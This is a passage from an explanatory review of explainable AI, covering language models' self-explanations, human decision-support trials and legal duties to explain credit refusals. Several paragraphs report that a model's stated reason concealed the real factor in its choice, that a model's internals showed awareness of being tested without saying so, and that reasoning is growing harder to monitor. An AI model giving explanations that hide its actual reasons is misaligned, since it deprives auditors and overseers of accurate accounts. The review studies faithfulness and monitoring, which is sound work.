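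The predictor was a language model, GPT-5-mini. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most important word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Sentence and words together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
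| Highlighted text, rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words had almost no value, probably because they lacked context. Adding words to the highlighted sentence made it less useful. Rewriting the highlighted text as a fluent explanation removed most of its value, so here too, good prose does not show that an explanation is useful. Step-by-step reasoning produced about five to seven times the gain of reasons the models wrote after answering.

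Much of that gain came from information about the passage rather than the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 points for their own reasoning, so only about 2 points depended on which model's reasoning was used. In one published example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, which gives a predictor most of the answer to the follow-up question about when that office was founded.

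A second predictor, DeepSeek-R1, produced a similar ranking for Llama's explanations, but Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions match people's. A person might get more from a highlighted word than GPT-5-mini did, or might not read a long chain of reasoning. The study covers only small models answering questions about a passage. For that kind of task, a developer who can show only one kind of explanation should start with the reasoning or the highlighted sentence.

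### How far to trust written reasons

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without accurately describing how the model reached them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that the faithfulness of self-explanations varied so much between models and datasets that people could not trust them in general.

Later evidence is more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a real case that differed in one or two features. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

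gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is one third of the 30 points needed to reach 100%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for part of the shortfall from 100%. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations produced a gain of 36%, but even a perfect predictor could have gained only 78%.

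Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This lowered the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so here too most of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. They interpret the remainder as self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage, perhaps because their outside model had acquired the same tendencies by training on the model's behaviour. Both results are compatible with models having a slight initial advantage in describing themselves, which an outside model can eliminate with enough examples.

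Despite the average gain, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An auditor who had read only the first explanation would have missed that the victims' sex affected its choice.

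*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that explanations, like answers, can vary between runs, and that asking for an explanation can make the answers worse. An auditor testing a written explanation should repeat the runs, and change the factors it cites as well as some it doesn't.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve, which would leave auditors unable to find some faults by reading it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement from Anthropic's interpretability team dated 3 December, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

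One approach is to translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One is trained to turn a list of internal values into a description, and the other is trained to rebuild the values from the description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description must carry information about the values. It doesn't directly reward readability or faithfulness, so a description could allow accurate rebuilding and still mislead a reader.

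The method has helped find problems that nobody had specified in advance. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although this didn't appear in its output. In a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than those without them.

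Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such translation tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their own audit findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt, and anyone who gets a lead from one of these text descriptions should do the same.

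## Choosing for people who decide with a model's advice

Because Ben scored 15, his application goes to a loan officer, who sees the score and decides whether to lend. A doctor reading a model's diagnosis and a buyer looking at an estimated house price are in a similar position. Unlike a developer or auditor, all three care about understanding the model only if it helps them decide well.

Suppose the officer has a letter from Ben's bank admitting that both late payments were the bank's mistake. An importance chart with Dina as the baseline shows that late payments cost Ben 20 points, so the officer can work out that Ben's score should be 35, enough for approval. A counterfactual with no late payments would show the same. Cara's application would not, because it doesn't show how much the late payments mattered. Without the letter, none of these explanations would help much, because they describe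 the model and the officer needs to know whether Ben will repay. An explanation is most likely to improve a decision when the reader can check the model's reasons against information the model didn't have.

### Why more reliance can be worse

Researchers often measure how often people follow a model's advice, which they call reliance. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and it can cancel out the benefit of following right advice more often. For yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer,

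change in accuracy = p × (rise in following right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in following wrong advice)

where p is the share of cases in which the advice is right. Suppose an explanation raises the share of right advice that people follow from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong advice they follow from 50% to 70%. With a model that is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy rises from 74% to 78%. With a model that is right only half the time, the same explanation lowers their accuracy from 65% to 60%.

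A trial's result therefore depends on how often its model is wrong, and researchers often include extra errors to see how people react. A team that wants to use such a result should redo this calculation with its own model's error rate.

### What an explanation adds to the advice

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. On average, people who got a model's advice with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who got the advice alone by only 0.09. If people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, those gains are about 8 points and just over 1 point. The two averages come from partly different experiments, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from the advice.

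Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias from problems such as unclear assignment to groups or participants excluded afterwards. The gain over advice alone was 0.28 in the experiments with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which does not differ significantly from zero.

A gain of one percentage point could still be worth having if it took no extra effort, but reading explanations takes time. These averages include neither that time nor anything people learn for later decisions.

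### Does the form matter?

Haag also calculated the gain over advice alone separately for three forms, in standard deviations:

| Form | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only the gain for attributions is significantly above zero, but the three forms do not differ significantly (p = 0.49). The interval for counterfactuals is so wide that they could be clearly better than attributions or clearly harmful. The counterfactual group also includes anchors, which give conditions that keep an outcome the same, so its average mixes two different kinds of explanation.

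One interpretation is that form doesn't matter, but Haag prefers one based on cognitive fit theory, according to which people do better when information is presented in a way that suits the task. A form might then help in one task and hurt in another, and the average would hide both effects. Haag cites a study by Herm in which people classified medical images with less effort and better results with attributions than with counterfactuals. In an investment task studied by Bauer and others, attributions changed how people weighed the information and sometimes made their decisions worse.

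The meta-analysis doesn't test this idea, because Haag did not sort the experiments by task. But if fit made a large difference, the results would probably vary between experiments by much more than chance. They varied moderately, and most of that variation came from five of the 68 comparisons. Without those five, the average gain was 0.10 and the remaining variation was not significantly more than chance. The five may be cases of unusually good or bad fit, but such cases would then be uncommon in the experiments so far.

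The averages also exclude some tasks in which the form of explanation seems to matter more. Haag left out experiments where people had to predict the model's output, and the sharp reversal between LIME and SHAP in the last section came from questions about the model and its training data. In those tasks, people had to get the answer from the explanation. People who have a model's advice can often be right just by following it, so an explanation can't help them as much.

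### Trials that compare several forms

The winners in single trials are less clear than they first seem. In the house-price trial by Röber and colleagues, 236 people estimated prices while seeing the model's estimate, and only counterfactuals with ranges did significantly better than no explanation.

The paper found no significant differences between the forms of explanation, although it describes intervals as clearly superior. On the paper's scale, the error fell by 0.16 with intervals, 0.12 with single counterfactuals and 0.10 with feature importances. Only the reduction with intervals was statistically significant, but it was just 0.04 larger than the reduction with single counterfactuals, which is little reason to prefer intervals.

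In a later part of the trial, participants chose between giving their own estimate and letting the model decide. People who had seen intervals chose the model more often than people who had seen no explanations. That was probably sensible, since people generally made larger errors when they used their own estimates. The extra reliance disappeared when three of the ten features were hidden. Röber and colleagues interpret the more accurate price estimates in the first part of the trial as a sign that people understood the model better, but people who had seen intervals were no better than the others at guessing what it would predict.

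Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, tested four forms of explanation on loan decisions. Their 288 participants, most with little lending experience, each accepted or rejected eight applications after eight practice cases. Some had no help, and others saw only the model's advice, with its confidence and accuracy. The rest saw this information plus one type of explanation, which was either three similar applications, SHAP scores, an anchor or three counterfactuals from DiCE.

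Cau and Spano expected SHAP scores to produce the most accurate decisions, but the scores did not. Counterfactuals came closest to a significant improvement (p = 0.0149) but just missed the threshold of 0.01, set to account for testing several hypotheses. Direct comparisons between the groups showed no significant differences, so the paper's claim that counterfactuals enhanced accuracy is too strong. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores.

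A follow-up analysis separated cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. The paper reports that when the advice was right, counterfactuals made people more likely to follow it but tended to lower their accuracy. These findings can't both be true in a yes-or-no task, where following right advice is the accurate choice. The numbers seem more consistent with counterfactuals helping people reject wrong advice and making little difference otherwise. This effect would be valuable if a new trial confirmed it.

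Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. In their trial, 286 people answered questions about short stories, such as what an imaginary person would prefer, after a simulated assistant suggested answers. No kind of explanation significantly changed people's accuracy, their trust in the assistant or how often they followed its suggestions. With only about 36 people per group, the trial could have missed moderate effects.

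Participants rated counterfactuals significantly clearer and more useful than the assistant without explanations, and rated a table of probabilities lowest. Across participants, these ratings correlated fairly well with trust (0.56) but only weakly with accuracy (0.15). Choosing the form that users rate highest may therefore increase their trust without improving their decisions much.

The two trials' results seem to conflict on whether counterfactuals are easy to understand, but the displays were very different. Silva and colleagues wrote theirs by hand in ordinary language, while Cau and Spano's participants had to compare an application with three rows of a table, each with 11 features. A lender could test DiCE's output written as a sentence before concluding that counterfactuals are too difficult for its staff.

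### One form, two uses

What people want from an explanation can change even within one task. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports what 32 laypeople said about each form in a card study. The four tasks were selling a house, checking a diabetes risk, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and studying for an exam on birds.

In the house and health tasks, participants considered counterfactual examples the most direct way to learn how to improve a result. One person deciding on renovations called the counterfactual "the only card I would choose". In the bird task, another participant liked seeing two similar species with their differences highlighted because it helped them remember the features, but worried that the card "will make me remember the wrong thing". A close comparison is useful to someone who knows both birds but mixes them up, but it can confuse someone who is still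 learning what either looks like. Jin and colleagues suggest showing counterfactuals only on request in such tasks.

The other forms had their own problems:

- Everyone understood feature attributions at once, but some assumed that the highest-scoring feature was the best one to change.
- Similar examples confused people when the examples had different predictions.
- Some people misread decision rules as instructions that humans had given to the model.

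Similar examples could also persuade people for a poor reason. One 33-year-old participant doubted a prediction of diabetes until they read about a patient who sounded like them. They described this as emotional trust, separate from the trust they got from the model's accuracy figures. One similar patient is weak evidence about anyone's risk, so a doctor's display should show how often such patients develop the disease.

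These are opinions about cards with invented content, so they don't show which form would lead to better decisions. They are more useful for finding misunderstandings before a team builds anything.

### Contrasting the advice with the user's likely choice

Most explanations of advice give the reasons for it without considering what the reader would have chosen. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that compare the advice with the reader's likely choice. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

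The foil came from a model of how laypeople choose:

1. Score each exercise by a weighted sum of how well it fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences.
2. Fit one set of weights to an expert's rankings and another to choices that laypeople made without help.
3. Use the expert weights to pick the exercise to recommend.
4. Use the lay weights to find the highest-scoring exercise other than the recommended one. This is the foil.
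5. Compare the two exercises on each aspect, using the expert weights, and keep only the aspects on which they differ.

GPT-4 then turned the result into prose. For Natalie, it wrote that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation would have listed everything in favour of pilates.

A lender could do the same for its staff. If past decisions show that loan officers tend to overlook debt, a typical officer would score Ana at 40 − 20 = 20 and expect a referral. The explanation could then focus on the 15 points her debt takes off and skip the late payments, which the officer has already counted.

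Participants answered five questions before getting any advice, 14 with advice and another five without it. On the last five, people who had seen the predicted foil were right 47% of the time, compared with 39% for people who had seen one-sided explanations and 32% for people who had never had advice. These figures are adjusted for each person's initial performance, and the group that had seen the predicted foil did significantly better than both of the others.

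The predicted foil may not have been essential. Later accuracy was 41% with a randomly chosen foil and 47% with the predicted one, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Another group chose an exercise first and then saw their own choice compared with the model's. Their later accuracy was 43%, also not significantly different from 47%, but they felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the predicted foil. Using people's actual choices as the foil therefore brought no measurable advantage, perhaps because people dislike having their answers corrected.

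This is one of the better results for any form of explanation, and Haag's averages exclude such effects on later decisions. But the last questions followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts. The task also used simple facts that people could learn quickly, such as which exercises improve flexibility. Buçinca and colleagues expect less learning in tasks such as hiring.

Contrastive explanations have done less well elsewhere. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked laypeople to rate six kinds of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. Contrastive explanations were not generally the easiest to understand or the most popular. The participants were judging decisions made about people rather than making decisions themselves, so the result doesn't contradict the exercise trial. Ahn and colleagues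 also cite one study in which contrastive explanations improved decisions about emotions in speech or faces, and another in which they didn't help people match their trust to the model's reliability.

### When the advice is wrong

None of the explanations in the exercise trial protected people from bad advice. When the model was wrong, people with one-sided explanations and people with the predicted foil both followed it 58% of the time. Across all the groups with advice, accuracy on these questions was 14%, compared with 29% for people without advice. The model was right on 10 of the 14 questions, so following it every time would have given 71% accuracy. People with advice averaged 56% overall, so they also rejected a lot of good advice.

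The design may partly explain why the contrasts didn't help. Whenever the model was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too, and usually a less popular choice among laypeople. The explanation then compared two wrong options and gave reasons for the model's choice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using contrastive explanations only when the model is confident.

That works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. In Cau and Spano's trial, the odds that people would follow the advice were about 3.4 times as high when the model's confidence was high. But the high-confidence advice was right in only two of four cases, and the low-confidence advice in three of four. The researchers chose the cases this way on purpose, and the trial shows how a misleading confidence figure could do more harm than a good explanation could undo.

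Buçinca and colleagues review other ways to reduce over-reliance. One is to have people decide before they see the advice, though they tend to dislike this. Another is to give evidence for both answers. In a fact-checking study, this made people less likely to accept a language model's wrong verdicts. A loan officer would see the best case for lending to Ben beside the best case against. An explanation that supports only the model's answer is a poor safeguard, because the reasons given for a wrong answer can be as convincing as those for a right one.

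Researchers have not settled which form of explanation causes the most over-reliance. According to Cau and Spano, Chen and others found signs that attributions increased over-reliance in a study of income predictions. In an earlier study of stock trading by Cau and others, people followed a confident but wrong model more often when shown examples than when shown attributions or rules.

### Expertise

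A person needs relevant knowledge to notice that a model's reasons are bad. Cau and Spano describe a study by Wang and Yin in which people used a model to predict reoffending. For people with some knowledge of the subject, feature contribution scores did the most to improve their understanding, their awareness of the model's uncertainty and the match between their trust and its reliability. This is a reason to consider these scores for an experienced loan officer, who can see if the model gives debt too much weight.

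Examples also require expertise, though of a different kind. The earlier trial with dog photographs showed that nearest neighbours can mislead laypeople who can't tell similar breeds apart. A specialist might spot the difference between two X-rays that look the same to everyone else. Examples suit people who can judge whether the similarity is relevant. For others, the display should at least mark what matched.

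The right foil changes with expertise too. An average layperson's choice is a poor guess at what a cardiologist has in mind. In a study by Jacobs and others that Buçinca and colleagues cite, clinicians wanted explanations that compared the model's suggestion with the existing standard of care. A hospital could take that foil from its treatment guidelines, without modeling its doctors. This is only a preference, however, and experts may still over-rely on AI, since earlier research suggests that they often rely on it in much the same way as other people.

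### What healthcare studies test

Hospitals have less evidence to guide them than the number of publications suggests. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications in detail and kept 82. Of the rejected papers, 84 had no evaluation with users, 39 did not evaluate the explanation, 19 used a simulated model and 18 tested people without the relevant medical knowledge.

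Most trials of decision support have tested feature-based explanations, with much less attention to rules and counterfactuals, according to Cau and Spano. A doctor's software is therefore likely to show attributions partly because researchers know them best. Herm's result with medical images gives some support for that choice, at least for classifying an image quickly. But a doctor choosing between two treatments may find a comparison with the standard treatment more useful than a list of scores.

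## Choosing for people affected by a decision

Ana may want to understand why the lender declined her, contest a mistake, get a different result next time, or judge whether the lender treated her fairly. She doesn't need to predict what the lender's model will do or use it to make a decision. An explanation that helps with one of her goals can be useless for another.

Suppose Ana has paid late only once, but the lender has confused her record with that of a customer who has three late payments. Her score should have been 15, and a person should have reviewed her application. If the lender names late payments as its main reason, Ana has grounds to check her record. If it tells her only that a debt of 10 would have led to a referral, she might pay off 5,000 to get a review she should have had anyway.

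A list of reasons such as "late payments, income, debt" doesn't show Ana whether she missed a referral by 5 points or by 50. It may not expose the mistake either, because she knows she has paid late once and won't be surprised to see "late payments" listed. To spot the mistake, she needs to see the number of late payments the lender used.

| Ana wants to | What helps most | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
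| Understand the decision | The lender's rule, or the main reasons and the threshold she missed | A similar case, such as Cara's |
| Contest an error | The data the lender used, with the main reasons | A counterfactual |
| Change the result | Counterfactuals she can act on, for each outcome she might want | A ranking of features |
| Judge fairness | Results for comparable applicants and for whole groups | Any explanation of her result alone |

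### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, lenders that refuse credit have to give reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Interp 9*, the part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary that covers notices of refusal, states that a lender must disclose the principal reasons but that the regulation sets no fixed number of them.

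The reasons must also be specific. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide for lenders from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation as ruling out two vague reasons: that the refusal followed internal standards, and that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. "You scored 5, and we refer applications that score 10 or more" makes the foil clear, but an American lender couldn't give that as the only reason.

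Specific reasons can still be uninformative. According to the commentary quoted in the same guide, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", because the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Ana's notice could therefore be three short phrases.

The main reasons also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. A lender could truthfully list either late payments or debt first for Ana, because late payments account for most of her shortfall against Dina, who was approved, and debt accounts for all of her shortfall against Ben, who was referred.

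The CFPB issued two circulars on how the duty applies to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. In Circular 2023-03 (2023), it warned lenders against picking a reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

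*Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, a second guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the bureau as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final". In the meantime, the bureau has decided not to enforce or rely on the guidance.

The withdrawal removed the bureau's official statement that a model's complexity is no excuse, but it did not exempt complex models. The circulars only interpreted a duty that comes from the Act and the regulation, and both remain. A copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile last checked for updates on 24 August 2026 still includes a sample notice with a section for the principal reasons.

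### The European right to an explanation

European law is less specific about the form of an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK mentioned socio-demographic data with "equal weighting" and suggested that her credit standing was very good, so it did not explain the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more.

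An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. (For Ana, these ranges would show that two late payments count the same as three.) The expert also wanted CK to see scores that the same rule had produced over a year, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

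The Court held that CK has a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The main purpose of this right is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It must do this even if the system is complex, and a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough.

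The judgment also discusses counterfactuals but doesn't require them. The Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, similarly says this could be appropriate. A lender can cite the ruling in support of counterfactual explanations but can't assume that every court will accept one as sufficient.

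A different part of the same GDPR article gives people access to their personal data, which lets them check it for errors. Ana would need that access to find the mistaken late payments, whatever form the explanation took.

The Court ruled that national law may not contain a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A company that wants to protect information has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

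Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are generally high-risk under the Act.

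Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 doesn't require a fully automated decision, so it could help someone like Ben, whose application went to a loan officer. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A formula that people wrote by hand, like the lender's, may also fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, so a lender should check the amended text before relying on that date.

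### Two notices for Ana

A notice by reasons, with Dina as the comparison, could look like this:

> We have declined your application. The principal reasons were:
> 1. Late payments
> 2. Income
> 3. Amount of debt

All three reasons are true, but Ana can't learn from them that paying off 5,000 would have got her a referral, or that a clean record would not have got her approved. She might also assume that one fewer late payment would have helped.

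A notice by changes could look like this:

> We have declined your application. A member of staff would have reviewed it if your debt had been 10,000 or less, or if your income had been 45,000 or more. We would have approved it if your income had exceeded your debt by at least 50,000.

Ana can plan with this explanation. It covers both outcomes she might have in mind and shows that approval is much further away than a referral. But it doesn't mention late payments, which took 20 points off her score, so she has no reason to check them. She also can't learn from it that, with a clean record, she would need an income only 30,000 above her debt to be approved.

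Neither notice would be safe to send everywhere. The second names no principal reasons, so it probably wouldn't satisfy the American rule. The GDPR requires a description of how the lender reached its decision, which the first notice hardly gives, and the second doesn't show Ana all the data the lender used.

The lender could send both explanations and add one line: "We used an income of 40,000, a debt of 15,000 and three late payments." That line would be more useful to her than either explanation for finding the mistake.

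### What both notices assume

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) argues that counterfactual and principal-reason notices share a problem. Both pick out only a few features, and whether the selection is useful depends on assumptions about the applicant's life and the model.

One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action a person can take. Ana can pay off debt if she has savings, but "raise your income by 5,000" isn't an action. She might ask for more hours, change jobs or take a course, and each could also affect her debt.

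Another assumption is that the data can show how to compare changes in different features. The usual distance measures rely on this when they scale each change by how much that feature varies among applicants, but this variation is a poor measure of the effort the change would take Ana.

The third assumption is that features matter only to this decision. If Ana sells her car to reduce her debt, she may lose the job she drives to. A notice that presents the sale as a small step towards a loan leaves out that risk.

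Both kinds of notice also tend to rely on the model being simple and stable, with two outcomes and features that each push the result in only one direction. But the lender's model has three outcomes, and it could change before Ana reapplies.

The criticism has partial answers. Most of it doesn't apply to someone who is looking for an error, because they don't need to be able to change anything. The lender can ask Ana what she is able to change, and offer several counterfactuals so that one is more likely to be feasible. In case its model changes, it can promise to honour the stated terms for a fixed period.

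Barocas and colleagues anticipate that last reply and see a paradox in it. Explanations are meant to protect people's freedom to decide for themselves, but to make one useful, the lender would have to learn a great deal about Ana's life and then judge what is best for her. A less intrusive version would let Ana enter her own limits into a tool and explore the options without giving the lender more information about herself.

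They also object that these notices give lenders a lot of unchecked power, since the lender chooses what to highlight. None of the replies removes that power. A tool that lets Ana test any change would reduce it but would also reveal more of the model, which the lender may want to keep secret.

### How hard is the change?

The objection about comparing changes is the easiest to test because researchers can ask people which change they would rather make. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* did this with imaginary loan refusals that involved income, credit score, type of employment, education and loan amount.

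In the pilot, 20 crowd workers chose between two ways of getting approved. One was nearer to the original application by the usual distance measure, and the other was better by a measure that weighted each feature by how hard the researchers thought it was to change. The workers preferred the nearer option about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. One participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrow less, a preference the researchers' weights had not allowed for.

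In the main study, 41 participants each attended two interviews. In the first, they made 25 choices, which the researchers used to estimate how hard each person found each kind of change. In the second, they chose between the nearest option and the one that these estimates ranked best for them, and they picked the second 80.2% of the time.

Plain distance therefore did better than the researchers' guesses about effort but much worse than weights based on people's own choices. A lender that doesn't know what Ana finds difficult may do better to show her several options than to guess.

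In the interviews, people also set limits on the changes they would consider. One participant would not consider an income rise of more than 20%, because it would mean changing jobs. Another ruled out any credit score above 780, which would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the numbers did not affect people's choices.

The researchers combined the two findings in a model that first discards any option beyond a person's limits and then picks the one that takes the least effort by that person's weights. It correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the pilot's 64%, because the sample was small and came from the study that had inspired the model, and the pilot had used different people and pairs of options. The 80.2% is better evidence that personal effort matters, although all of these people were imagining a loan rather than applying for one.

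For Ana, raising her income to 65 and raising it to 50 while paying off all her debt both require changes of 25,000 in total. If she finds it three times as hard to raise her income by 1,000 as to pay off 1,000, the second option takes less effort (45 units against 75). But if she can't raise her income by more than 20%, to 48, paying off all her debt would bring her score only to 28, enough for a referral but not an approval. It would help her to know that before she started.

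### A single value or a range

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues tested ways of presenting counterfactuals. They showed a series of loan refusals to 252 people, divided into six groups. Three groups saw a single target value for each feature, and the other three saw a range in which approval was guaranteed. In each set of three, one group saw this information in a table, one in sentences and one on number lines.

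Participants answered 12 questions, four of each of three kinds: identifying the change most likely to bring approval, predicting the result of a new application, and identifying the feature of an approved application in which a small change would be most likely to lead to rejection. People who saw ranges got 9.24 questions right on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw single values. People who saw ranges also felt they understood the system better.

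That is a very large difference, but the test favoured ranges because many of the questions involved applications that didn't match the single values exactly, and a single value gives no information about those. Real applicants are in the same position, since few will end up with exactly the debt they aimed for. At least 45 of the people who saw single values seem to have assumed that an application close to the target would succeed. Ana would make that mistake if she stopped at a debt of 10.5.

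Ranges had no significant advantage over single values in the house-price trial described earlier. Participants could see the model's own estimate while they estimated a price, so they could do well without knowing how the model would treat other houses. An applicant planning a change can't see in advance what the model would decide after that change.

The display had no significant effect on understanding, but people were faster with number lines (about 6 minutes) than with sentences (just over 8). Ranges made people more confident in their predictions when shown in a table or in sentences, but not on number lines. It therefore makes sense to choose the type of counterfactual before deciding how to display it. Ana's second notice already uses a range, "10,000 or less."

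### What people read into an explanation

An applicant can understand every word of a notice and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured both kinds of understanding. They recruited 200 people in Britain, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and showed each of them four explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease:

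- the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree
- a chart of how the prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual
- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For instance, the importance chart shows that the model relies on body mass index but not whether a higher index raises the predicted risk.

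People judged the first kind of statement correctly 85% of the time with the two-feature chart, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When the explanation couldn't settle a statement, participants recognised this 39% of the time with counterfactuals and significantly less often with the other three. So the two-feature chart and the importance chart, which people understood best and rated easiest to understand, were also among the forms from which they most often drew conclusions the explanation didn't support.

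Even 39% is a poor result, since guessing among three answers would give 33%. "Impossible to infer" was the right answer to half of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average. They seem to have assumed that an explanation would answer any question asked with it. With the importance chart and the model itself, people who read too much into the explanation were more confident than people who didn't.

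Each form had its own statements, so some of the differences may arise because some false conclusions were more tempting than others. The lender can still use the study to guard against specific mistakes. Counterfactuals tempted people to conclude that the features mentioned were the most important ones. Ana could similarly conclude from the second notice that her late payments hardly mattered.

Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding an explanation of another kind. Under the list of reasons, the lender could write, "Improving one of these may not change the result", and under the changes, "Other information also affected this decision." Nobody in this study saw such warnings, so the lender would need to test whether applicants notice them.

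### Judging whether the decision was fair

Researchers have studied which explanations make decisions seem fair. VanNostrand and colleagues report that in studies by Schoeffer and others and by Yurrita and others, people rated decisions as fairest when the explanation text combined a counterfactual with feature importances. In work by Binns and others, counterfactuals made decisions seem more just, but the type of decision mattered more than the explanation. Van Berkel and others found that people judged loan and reoffending predictions fairer when they read a summary of the data than when they saw the data in a scatterplot.

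The last result is a reason for caution about the others, because a scatterplot doesn't make a lender less fair. If the display can change people's ratings, a high rating is weak evidence that a decision was fair. Xuan and colleagues also describe work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who deliberately built explanations that disguised a model's unfairness. A lender that chose the notices applicants rated as fairest could end up discouraging justified complaints.

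To judge fairness, Ana would need to know how the lender treats other people. Ben's record would help a little, because she could see that he had the same income, owed less and got further. But one comparison can't show whether the lender favours a group, and the lender can't simply give her Ben's financial details.

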